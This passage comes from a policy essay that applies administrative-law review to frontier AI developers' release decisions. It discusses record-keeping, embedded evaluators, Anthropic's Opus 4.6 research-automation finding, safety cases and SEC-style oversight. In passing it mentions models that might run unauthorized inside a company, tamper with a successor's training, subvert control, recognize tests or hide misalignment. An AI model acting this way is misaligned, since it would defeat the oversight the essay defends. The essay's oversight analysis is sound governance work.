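The clause sets definite conditions that a reviewer can check, but much of the evidence would be about another company. OpenAI would need to know how capable the rival's model was and how well its safeguards worked, and the rival's public system card may not include either. A reviewer should therefore expect OpenAI to have run its own tests on the rival's model, since anyone can usually test a model once it is on sale.

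*Overton Park* let cost outweigh protecting the park only in unusual cases, and a competitor's release should get similarly limited weight. OpenAI's stated reason for the last condition in its clause is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." If a company could cite a competitor whenever safeguards became expensive, its framework would not withstand the competitive pressure it was meant to resist. Anthropic also requires its board to approve any release that depends heavily on this argument, which is a useful check because the directors would have to take responsibility for the reason before the company acted on it.

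## What record would a developer need to keep of a release decision?

Anthropic's directors can take responsibility for a risky argument only if someone presents it to them before the release, and a reviewer can confirm that they took responsibility only if a dated document shows it. A company also needs dated documents to show that it weighed any other factor, such as a worrying test result, because its staff's memories a year later are poor evidence. When a court reviews an agency's decision, the agency must hand over the material it had when it decided. Developers produce much of the same kind of material, but neither SB 53 nor the proposed FRONTIER Act requires them to assemble it, with their reasons, for each release.

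### What belongs in the file

To review the company's decision in the earlier biological-weapons example, with its forty-person trial and the virologist's doubts, an outsider would need:

- the plan for the trial, written before anyone saw results, including how wide a gap between the groups the company would treat as significant;
- the results of every trial, including any that staff stopped early or thought had gone wrong, and the version of the model that each one used;
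- the virologist's notes and any objections from staff, with the answers they received;
- the options the company considered, such as stricter filters, a release to vetted laboratories only, or a larger trial first;
- a statement connecting this evidence to the chosen option, which the people who made the decision signed and dated before the release.

The company has to include every trial because it could otherwise report only the one whose result it preferred. Suppose the model does help amateurs, but a trial of this size would miss the effect 20 percent of the time. A company that ran four trials would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one reassuring result (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59). Each trial could be run honestly and well, and a reviewer who saw only the reassuring one would find nothing wrong with it.

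A record that includes staff objections would give a reviewer more than courts usually get from agencies. But an agency making a rule has to answer outside critics, and a developer usually has none before a release, so its own staff may be the only informed people in a position to object.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a comparable file, the "Model and System Dossier", for agencies that use AI in their decisions. It would cover test results, attempts to make the system fail, a log of changes and the officials responsible. An agency that could not fix a weakness would have to explain why it used the system anyway. Caputo took some of the idea from AI companies' safety frameworks, so developers would recognize most of it. However, the dossier mainly describes a system and would not show whether anyone had considered a delay.

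### What developers already write

System cards generally report a selection of tests and the company's conclusions. Anthropic's Risk Reports add an argument, but the company has more supporting material than it publishes. For one review, METR used a version of an earlier report that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text. METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

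The public and private versions can differ on an important point. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed "plausible." METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but anyone who relied on it would be reviewing a firmer finding than the one Anthropic had made.

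The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring a statement of reasons. Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the code must send the AI Office a model report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes how the company decided to proceed. The report must also name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public sees at most a summary, and the code does not clearly require the company to include its staff's objections or the options it rejected.

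### When does a company decide?

Courts wait until an agency has finished deliberating before they review its decision. A developer's deliberations may have no single end point. OpenAI made a series of decisions about Astra's internal use and training before it approved the release. Staff may use a model for months before customers do, and the company may update it every few weeks after release.

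The first release decision that needs a record is the one to let staff use the model, because some of the danger comes before public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might also run without authorization inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor.

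Reviewers could instead examine companies at fixed times. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during a single month, whether or not a release was due. Such a review can reveal a danger that no release decision covered. But it examines the company's general situation, so the company may have no particular choice to justify.

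A developer could do both by keeping a record whenever it gives a model to a new group of people, gives it new powers such as internet access, or weakens a safeguard. Periodic reviews could then look for decisions the company had not recognized as decisions.

Updates need their own rule. Caputo would require agencies to give notice and an explanation when a change to an AI system materially affects its results, with the threshold for a material change set in advance. Under a similar rule, a developer would have to run the same danger tests on each update and compare it with the last version that had a full record, not just the previous version. If a 5 percent rise in a test score triggered a new decision, and each update raised the score by 4 percent over the previous one, no single update would trigger a new decision, but six would raise the score by 27 percent (1.04⁶ ≈ 1.27).

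The documents also change. METR (2026) published reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an account of the differences. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as METR asked questions. Answering them probably improved the report, but it also added material that Anthropic had not written down beforehand. If the developer keeps every dated version, which takes little effort, a reviewer can judge the decision on the version that existed at the time.

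### New reasons and new evidence

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, relying partly on a survey of the model's users. METR (2026) found that the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. On this evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because of evidence that appeared after the release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

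Under the record rule, a court would have sent Anthropic's finding back even though it was probably right. Anthropic could then have made the same finding again and cited METR's tests. It could not have defended the original release by citing the lack of bad news afterward, because that evidence did not exist when it decided, and accepting it would reward a company for being lucky.

The ban on late reasons bars a company from defending an old decision with new arguments about facts it already had. The company can still make a new decision based on new evidence, such as a test run after the release. If someone discovers a week after release that a simple trick defeats the model's filters, the company should restrict the model at once and write up its reasons afterwards. Reassuring evidence can also support a new decision, with a new date and signature, as *Regents* allows for agencies. It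 would be reasonable to let a company tighten safeguards first and explain later, but to require a complete record before it loosens them.

A company could abuse this freedom by making a "new" decision every time a reviewer found a gap, while the model stayed on sale. When an agency loses in court, the court usually vacates its decision, which discourages this. A private reviewer has no such power unless a contract or statute grants it, for example by barring any wider release until the company completes the new record.

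### Trade secrets and dangerous details

The file would contain some information that nobody should publish, such as advice that helped volunteers with weapons-related work, and some that would help competitors. Courts have a standard way to handle trade secrets. The judge sees everything, the other side's lawyers and experts see it under a protective order that forbids them to share it, and the public sees only the parts that aren't secret. Caputo recommends the same treatment for AI systems that agencies buy from private companies.

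Developers have begun to give trusted outsiders access to material they don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have "employee-like" access, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic may require redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions.

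METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use a codename for it. But an organization that holds several companies' secrets is a target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses. Keeping the file on the developer's premises and devices would reduce this risk.

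Everyone else is harder to satisfy. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models took eleven weeks and about fifteen interviews with staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR could state its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers.

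When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." This is like a court case in which the judge has seen a file that the other side's experts have not.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because outsiders could then tell which assessors are competent, making it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. Some of the redacted evidence may be too sensitive to publish, but a second assessor could read it under the same secrecy terms and say whether METR's conclusions followed from it. One candidate is the UK's AI Security Institute, which already works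 with Anthropic on its models' safety.

### The terms at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce have published fairly detailed terms. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with a defined scope of access.

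| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks, August to October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Whether models would subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable | Non-public information, on request; no publishing on internal-only models |
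| What assessors may disclose about limits | Whether redactions affected findings | How redactions affect conclusions | Requests OpenAI refused, and the effect on conclusions |

The right to describe redactions is valuable because readers of METR's report at least know that evidence is missing, whereas a system card need not mention a test that the company left out. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over OpenAI will see findings that the public can't.

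These terms would not yet support a review of a release decision. All three projects study models or research, while METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports come closer to checking a company's reasoning. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation, the structured arguments that a model is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, whereas an agency can't choose which parts of its record a court reads. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its project, which may prevent a clear answer. OpenAI has replied to critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

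### Lawyers and privilege

A developer probably could not withhold most of the file by routing its risk assessments through its lawyers. American law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers that are made for legal advice, along with material prepared for a lawsuit. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that attorney-client privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer, not the underlying facts, so test results stay available. A lawyer's involvement also doesn't make an ordinary business document privileged. After a 2019 data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered it to give customers' lawyers an outside firm's report on the cause. The bank's lawyers had arranged the report, but the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. A developer whose own framework requires a risk assessment before each release would have trouble arguing that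 it wrote the assessment for a lawsuit.

Sharing privileged advice is a bigger difficulty, because a company that voluntarily shows it to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and people who later sue the company can demand the same document. Congress lets banks give privileged material to their federal supervisors without waiving the privilege against anyone else. A statute on reviewing developers could give them the same protection, but a contract between a developer and an assessor could not, because it would not bind the people who sue.

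### Candor and staged documents

Even without lawyers, staff may soften what they write if they expect outsiders to read it. Congress had a similar worry about air crashes and barred people from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. It could also keep a developer's internal objections out of damages suits while leaving the test results available. Victims would lose some of their best evidence, but staff might not write the objections down without the protection.

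Staff also need to be able to speak safely. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* notes that civil service and whistleblower protections help agency staff give their candid views. Staff at private companies have fewer protections. SB 53 protects some safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to their superiors, but it does not mention private assessors.

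OpenAI's terms also limit whom Apollo can talk to. Apollo may talk freely only to pre-approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has a fair reason for this rule, since an offhand remark may be wrong, but it may not want to confirm the account of an employee who disagreed with a release. Apollo is at least allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm the information.

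Even a complete file can mislead if staff wrote it for the reviewer after the real decision. Mowshowitz warns in *Anthropic Risk Report* that companies rushing toward a release are likely to rationalize their way around thresholds. Challengers in the census case needed documents beyond the file to expose the pretext. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors can see its internal Slack messages, where such evidence would probably be.

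A reviewer who could read the messages from the weeks before a decision would be much more likely to notice that the company had already made up its mind. But staff who knew their messages could be reviewed might move sensitive conversations to the phone. A rule could also require the company to deposit its test plan with an outside reviewer before testing starts, as medical researchers register their trials. That rule would be harder to evade, because nobody can adjust the plan to fit results that don't exist yet.

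### Reasons that an AI wrote

A developer could ask one of its own models to draft the statement of reasons, and agencies may be tempted to use AI in the same way. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone standard, and it confidently recommended lowering the standard from 70 parts per billion to 60. He concludes that the EPA could not lawfully rely on that answer alone, because officials must study the evidence and compare the alternatives themselves. They may use AI for tasks such as sorting public comments or editing drafts. One court's test for an agency's use of computer models was whether "ultimate responsibility for the policy decision remains with the agency rather than the computer."

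The Regulatory Review article points out that a model asked to explain its answer may give a reason other than the one that produced it, which resembles pretext though nobody means to deceive. If executives choose a release date and a model then writes the justification, the text may cite real evidence accurately and still have nothing to do with why they chose that date.

Polished reasons also used to be some evidence of effort, since a person had to work through the material to write them. A model can now write persuasive cases for and against release from the same file within minutes. Caputo's remedies would help with some of this. They include checking every citation against the record, watching for officials who approve AI recommendations too quickly to have read them, and requiring a person to give their own reasons in the most serious cases. For a release, the executives who sign could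 write the central explanation themselves, and the company could keep the model's instructions and drafts. The instructions would show whether someone had asked the model what the evidence supported or told it which answer to defend.

AI could also help the reviewer. Cobbe and colleagues worried that too many documents would overwhelm a reviewer, but a model can search thousands of messages for a test omitted from the final statement. The reviewer would still have to read whatever the model found, and would do better to use one from a company other than the developer under review.

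## What would the review find in an actual AI threshold decision?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, after finding that the model had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The decision is a good test case because Anthropic published its main reasons and later showed METR some of the private evidence behind them. METR has also assessed newer models, but Anthropic redacted much more of the evidence from that work.

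### How Anthropic reached its finding

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Automated tests had usually supplied that proof, but Opus 4.6 did so well on most of them that they no longer helped. Anthropic acknowledged this in a passage of the system card quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). In one test, the model used an experimental setup to make a piece of code run 427 times faster. The threshold was 100 times, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work, according to the LessWrong post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Estimates of how much the model raised people's productivity ranged from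 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or twice as much work.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50 percent. Eleven of the 16 chose it.

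Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its February Risk Report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

### METR's objections

Anthropic argued that if the model could not replace an entry-level researcher, it could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, meaning that signs of automation should appear there first. It concluded that the model could not automate research in any important field, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low.

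METR found problems at most of these steps, beginning with the survey. The 16 employees would have given the same unanimous answer whether they all privately put the chance at 1 percent or 40 percent. METR also doubted that employees could judge this accurately, because its own experiments had shown that people estimate AI's effect on their work poorly.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title mentioned ASL-4, the safety level that staff were trying to rule in or out, and a label above the main question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see." Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so nobody would have found out if two of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

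The later steps also had gaps. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would show signs of automation before weapons research or hacking did. It also did not explain why anything short of full automation would be safe. METR described a case in which AI does all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up enormously without the model ever meeting Anthropic's test.

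METR rated five of the report's main claims. It found significant problems in the reasoning for three of them, but agreed with four and was uncertain about the other, that the lack of full automation was enough to consider the risk low. Without the outside evidence that led it to agree about the overall risk, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have called some of the problems critical.

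METR's position was weaker than a court's. Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, though it did not use the veto or redact anything. METR started work on March 6, a month after the release, and published its findings in May. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Applying the four grounds

A reviewer using the *State Farm* test would first look for improper factors. Neither METR nor the published explanation points to a commercial reason for the finding. The survey's wording suggests that Anthropic expected a particular answer, but it might still have accepted a different one. A strict reviewer would ask to see internal messages from the weeks before the release.

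The next ground, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, is more serious. Anthropic's threshold concerned full automation, but the Risk Report went further and concluded that the overall risk was very low. Partial automation matters a great deal to that conclusion. NHTSA made a similar jump in *State Farm* when it found a problem with one kind of seatbelt and dropped the whole requirement. A lenient reviewer would still say that Anthropic had answered the question its policy required it to answer, and the company had also monitored its research for signs of acceleration.

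Anthropic's explanation most clearly ran counter to the evidence where it counted a missing answer as a no. This error is probably harmless by itself, because fifteen reassuring answers would have supported the finding almost as well as sixteen. A strict reviewer would object more to how easily Anthropic set aside the original answers of nearly a third of its sample, though Anthropic disclosed those answers and its explanation in the system card.

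Neither reviewer would call the finding implausible. METR agreed with it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, accepted that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but complained that the system for making such decisions had "broken down."

The remaining test is whether the facts rationally connect to the choice. Anthropic established that most of the employees it asked thought replacement within three months was less likely than not. But the policy required it to show that the model was sufficiently below the threshold, and a chance of up to 50 percent does not show that.

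| Question | Lenient reviewer | Strict reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Improper factors? | None visible | None proved, but asks for internal messages |
| Important aspect ignored? | No, the threshold covers only full automation | Yes, the danger from partial automation |
| Contrary to the evidence? | No, one harmless misstatement | Yes, set aside five answers too easily |
| Implausible? | No | No |
| Facts connected to the choice? | Well enough for an expert prediction | No, "below 50 percent" proves too little |
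| Result | Uphold | Send back |

The strict reviewer has the better argument because Anthropic could easily have added an answer such as "below 1 percent," as METR recommended, and asked more people. The lenient reviewer would have a stronger case if the policy had required Anthropic only to form a reasonable opinion.

### Were the reasons on paper before the release?

Anthropic would pass the *Chenery* test on the threshold finding itself. The system card released with the model reported the results of the tests, the survey and the follow-ups with five employees, so a reviewer can judge the finding on the reasons Anthropic gave at the time.

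Other parts of Anthropic's case came after the release. Its policy required a written argument about the dangers of misalignment for any model past the threshold. Anthropic decided to write one for Opus 4.6 anyway, but promised it only "shortly after this launch." The first version that METR reviewed is dated February 11, six days after the release. Writing it was a sensible precaution, but customers already had the model. The Risk Report, which contains the claim about AI research as an early proxy, also followed the release.

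Starting in March, Anthropic sent METR more evidence, including an analysis of how staff used the model, scores on a combined index of benchmarks, and examples of the model's mistakes. This evidence meaningfully lowered METR's estimate of the risk. If Anthropic's staff had the evidence when they made the decision, it belonged in the record, but only dated notes could show whether the people who approved the release had relied on it.

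Anthropic could correct its description of the survey without breaking the rule, because the correction would clarify the old evidence and not add a new reason. METR expected the correction and prepared a second version of the review that dropped the complaint.

### What later models changed

Anthropic has since replaced this threshold with the one based on a doubled pace of progress. The July version counts progress the company expects as well as what it has observed, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

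In the August Risk Report, Anthropic found that it had not reached the new threshold but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

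METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's speed shows why a reviewer would have trouble rejecting either answer. Most of the team judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but a rate of 1.3 or three times the old one would not have surprised them, Brinsa reports. One calculation gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on an assumption about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, and the data fitted most versions about equally well. With a threshold at two, a company could reasonably conclude that it had or had not crossed it, but not with much confidence.

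In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

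A reviewer applying *Fox* would accept the change, because Anthropic acknowledged it and gave a reason. The reviewer would still want to know what the company had learned since its previous filing, in which it told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The July wording already covered expected progress, so if Anthropic had the same expectations in August, its finding that month was probably wrong.

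Anthropic also reworded its threshold for novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old version covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In the August report, Anthropic accepted that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but found that they did not meet the new threshold, though the same evidence might have put them past the old one.

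Anthropic listed both rewordings near the start of that report, so it did not silently depart from its old policy. It may have good reasons for the new wording. But a reviewer should ask it to state whether any model would have crossed the old threshold, because readers cannot otherwise tell whether the danger or the definition changed.

### Is "we cannot rule it out" a good enough reason?

In May 2025, Anthropic made a threshold decision in the opposite direction. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, without finding that the model needed them. The relevant threshold was significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained that it could no longer clearly rule out such help, as it had for every earlier model. In one trial, people who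 used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet.

"We cannot rule it out" is not an adequate reason alone. Nobody can rule out most dangers, and under *State Farm*, an agency cannot cite "substantial uncertainty" without explaining it. The phrase also covers very different probabilities. Suppose a model past the threshold would cause an expected $4 billion in harm without extra safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. If the chance that the model is past the threshold is 5 percent, the safeguards are worth $100 million (0.05 × 0.5 × $4 billion). If it is 0.01 percent, they are worth $200,000. A company could truthfully use the phrase in both cases, just as Anthropic's employees could choose "below 50 percent" for almost any belief about Opus 4.6.

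The Opus 4 decision was adequate because Anthropic pointed to a trial suggesting that the danger was realistic and to a policy specifying what to do when it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold. The mistake it risked was also fairly minor, since unnecessary filters would block some legitimate biology questions and cost money to run. An agency or a company can act on less evidence when it is adding protection. In *Ethyl*, for example, the court let the EPA limit lead in gasoline without proof that exhaust fumes had harmed anyone.

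Doubt does not justify removing safeguards in the way it justifies adopting them. Anthropic left open the possibility of relaxing the Opus 4 safeguards if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. That would have required a finding, based on evidence, that the model could not give significant help. Otherwise a company could adopt safeguards because it was unsure and later drop them for the same reason.

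The two decisions are hard to reconcile. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out a danger and adopted the stronger safeguards. In February 2026 its usual tests again failed to rule out a danger, but this time it used the survey to rule it out. Anthropic might answer that the employees knew the work they were judging, and that it wrote the misalignment report as though the model had crossed the threshold. Those are plausible reasons for treating the cases differently, and a reviewer would expect the company to have given them.

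### What a safety case would add

Someone checking the Opus 4.6 finding has to reconstruct the argument from a system card, a Risk Report and METR's review. A safety case would put it in one place. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and companies in fields such as nuclear power and railways write them for regulators. The writer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims that would together prove it, and attaches evidence to each one. The claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automated research would need at least three supporting claims:

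- The model cannot fully automate AI research. Anthropic's evidence was the survey.
- Signs of dangerous automation would appear in AI research before other fields. Anthropic stated this without arguing for it.
- Speeding up research without fully automating it would not be dangerous enough to matter. Anthropic did not address this.

When the argument is written this way, a reviewer can see what is missing without knowing much about AI research. The company would probably also notice the gap while writing the argument, when it could still run another test.

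Anthropic uses much the same structure for misalignment in its August report. One claim is that severe hidden misalignment, affecting a model's behavior across many situations, is very unlikely. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behavior. Each of the four is only a claim that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely."

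Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment, or odds of 1 to 4, and each piece of evidence halves the odds. After four pieces, the odds are 1 to 64, or about 1.5 percent. If all four depend on the same assumption, they may count as only one, which leaves odds of 1 to 8, or about 11 percent. For example, they might all assume that models behave the same way whether or not they know they are being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer could ask how many of the four pieces of evidence would hold up if they did.

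A neatly structured document can still lack careful thought. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although it had a completed safety case. The official review found that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers could make the same mistake by treating a previous model's uneventful release as proof that the next one is safe.

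### Remedies for a model already in use

If a reviewer with a court's powers applied *Allied-Signal* and sent the Opus 4.6 finding back, the model would probably stay on sale in the meantime. Anthropic could probably justify its finding again, using a better survey and METR's tests, and a sudden withdrawal would interrupt the work of many customers. A sensible order would set a deadline for the new explanation and bar the company from releasing the model more widely or weakening its safeguards before then.

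Withdrawal would be more appropriate if the defect left real doubt about a serious danger, for example if the company had ignored a test in which its filters failed. A developer can withdraw a model quickly if customers reach it only through the company's own servers or those of its partners. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, after the government's export-control order. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, the system card stayed public during the suspension, so outsiders could still examine the company's reasons.

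A reviewer could also order something between these two, such as limiting a model to vetted laboratories or turning off its internet access. The limits should match the danger. Withdrawing Opus 4.6 from customers, for example, would do little about automated AI research, because most of that risk comes from the company's own use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's models write a large majority of the code the company adds to its products, and Brinsa notes that staff may use a model that is never released to the public. If the finding on this threshold were defective, a reviewer would do better to restrict the model's role in building its successor until the company had corrected its reasoning.

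Even a complete withdrawal can't take back advice the model gave an attacker or undo its contributions to a successor model. Delay makes this worse. METR published its review of the Opus 4.6 finding three months after the release, and Anthropic would have had that long to use the model in its own research.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as files that anyone can download. Nobody can recall the weights after that. Each copy runs on its owner's computer, where the developer cannot switch it off, update it or watch how people use it. Filters on the developer's servers do not apply to these copies, and a skilled user can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer could withdraw its license and ask websites to delete the files, which would discourage casual users and law-abiding companies, but anyone planning an attack could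 keep a copy or get one from somebody else.

For such a model, vacatur would have almost no practical effect. Remand could improve the next decision, but for this one it would only produce a better explanation of an irreversible act. A reviewer would have to examine the reasons before publication and have the power to delay it. Such a delay would resemble the Supreme Court's order in *Ohio v. EPA*, which suspended the ozone plan while the litigation continued.

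A developer could make that easier by offering the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. It could then fix problems while it still controlled every copy, and cite evidence from real use in its reasons for publication. But that evidence would come from users who knew the company was watching and could cut them off, so it would be weak evidence of what people might do with a copy that nobody could monitor. The developer would therefore also have to test the model with its filters off and its refusals trained away.

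## How does the SEC review private self-regulators, and could an AI body be supervised the same way?

A reviewer that can delay a model's release needs legal power, but outside assessors such as METR have only the access that developers grant them. US securities law gives some private bodies legal power over their industries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded nonprofit, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business. The SEC supervises FINRA, and courts review the SEC's decisions. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), as are the stock exchanges and the clearing agencies that settle trades. In July 2026 the head of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI, and the Treasury secretary was reportedly working on one.

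### Who checks whom

More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to FINRA. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that no firm may trade securities for customers without joining. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 sets out how the SEC supervises self-regulatory organizations (SROs), in a section of the U.S. Code titled *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*. An SRO that wants to change a rule must file the change with the SEC and explain its basis and purpose. The SEC invites public comment, then must approve the change if it finds the change consistent with the Act and otherwise disapprove it. The SRO has the burden of showing this consistency. The process can last up to 240 days, and if the SEC misses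 its deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect as soon as the SRO files them, but the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also rewrite the rules of most SROs if it publishes its reasons and the facts behind them.

When FINRA punishes a broker, it must notify the SEC. The broker has 30 days to appeal, and the SEC can also review the case on its own initiative. The SEC decides for itself whether the broker did what FINRA found, whether that broke a rule, and whether FINRA applied the rule consistently with the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act. It can reduce or cancel a penalty that is "excessive or oppressive." This is much closer to deciding the case again than to hard-look review.

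An SRO must also follow its own rules, so Congress has in effect written the *Accardi* principle into the statute. It must also enforce those rules against its members unless it has a reasonable excuse. If it fails to do either, the SEC can censure it, restrict its activities or revoke its registration.

Under the U.S. Code's *Court review of orders and rules*, anyone harmed by a final SEC order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The court works from the SEC's record and must accept the SEC's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable person could find adequate. It also applies arbitrary-and-capricious review.

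| Decision under review | Reviewer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A broker's conduct | FINRA | Did the broker break a rule? |
| FINRA's penalty | SEC | Did the broker do it, did it break a valid rule, and is the penalty excessive? |
| An SRO's new rule | SEC | Has the SRO shown that the rule is consistent with the Act? |
| The SEC's order | Federal appeals court | Does substantial evidence support it, and did the SEC explain it adequately? |

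The courts can afford to defer because the SEC is supposed to have examined the matter thoroughly. In 2016 it had not.

### "Took OCC's word for it"

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) is the only clearing agency for options listed on US exchanges. In 2014 it decided it had too little capital to cover a serious business loss. It had $25 million and wanted another $222 million immediately, plus a promise of $117 million more for emergencies.

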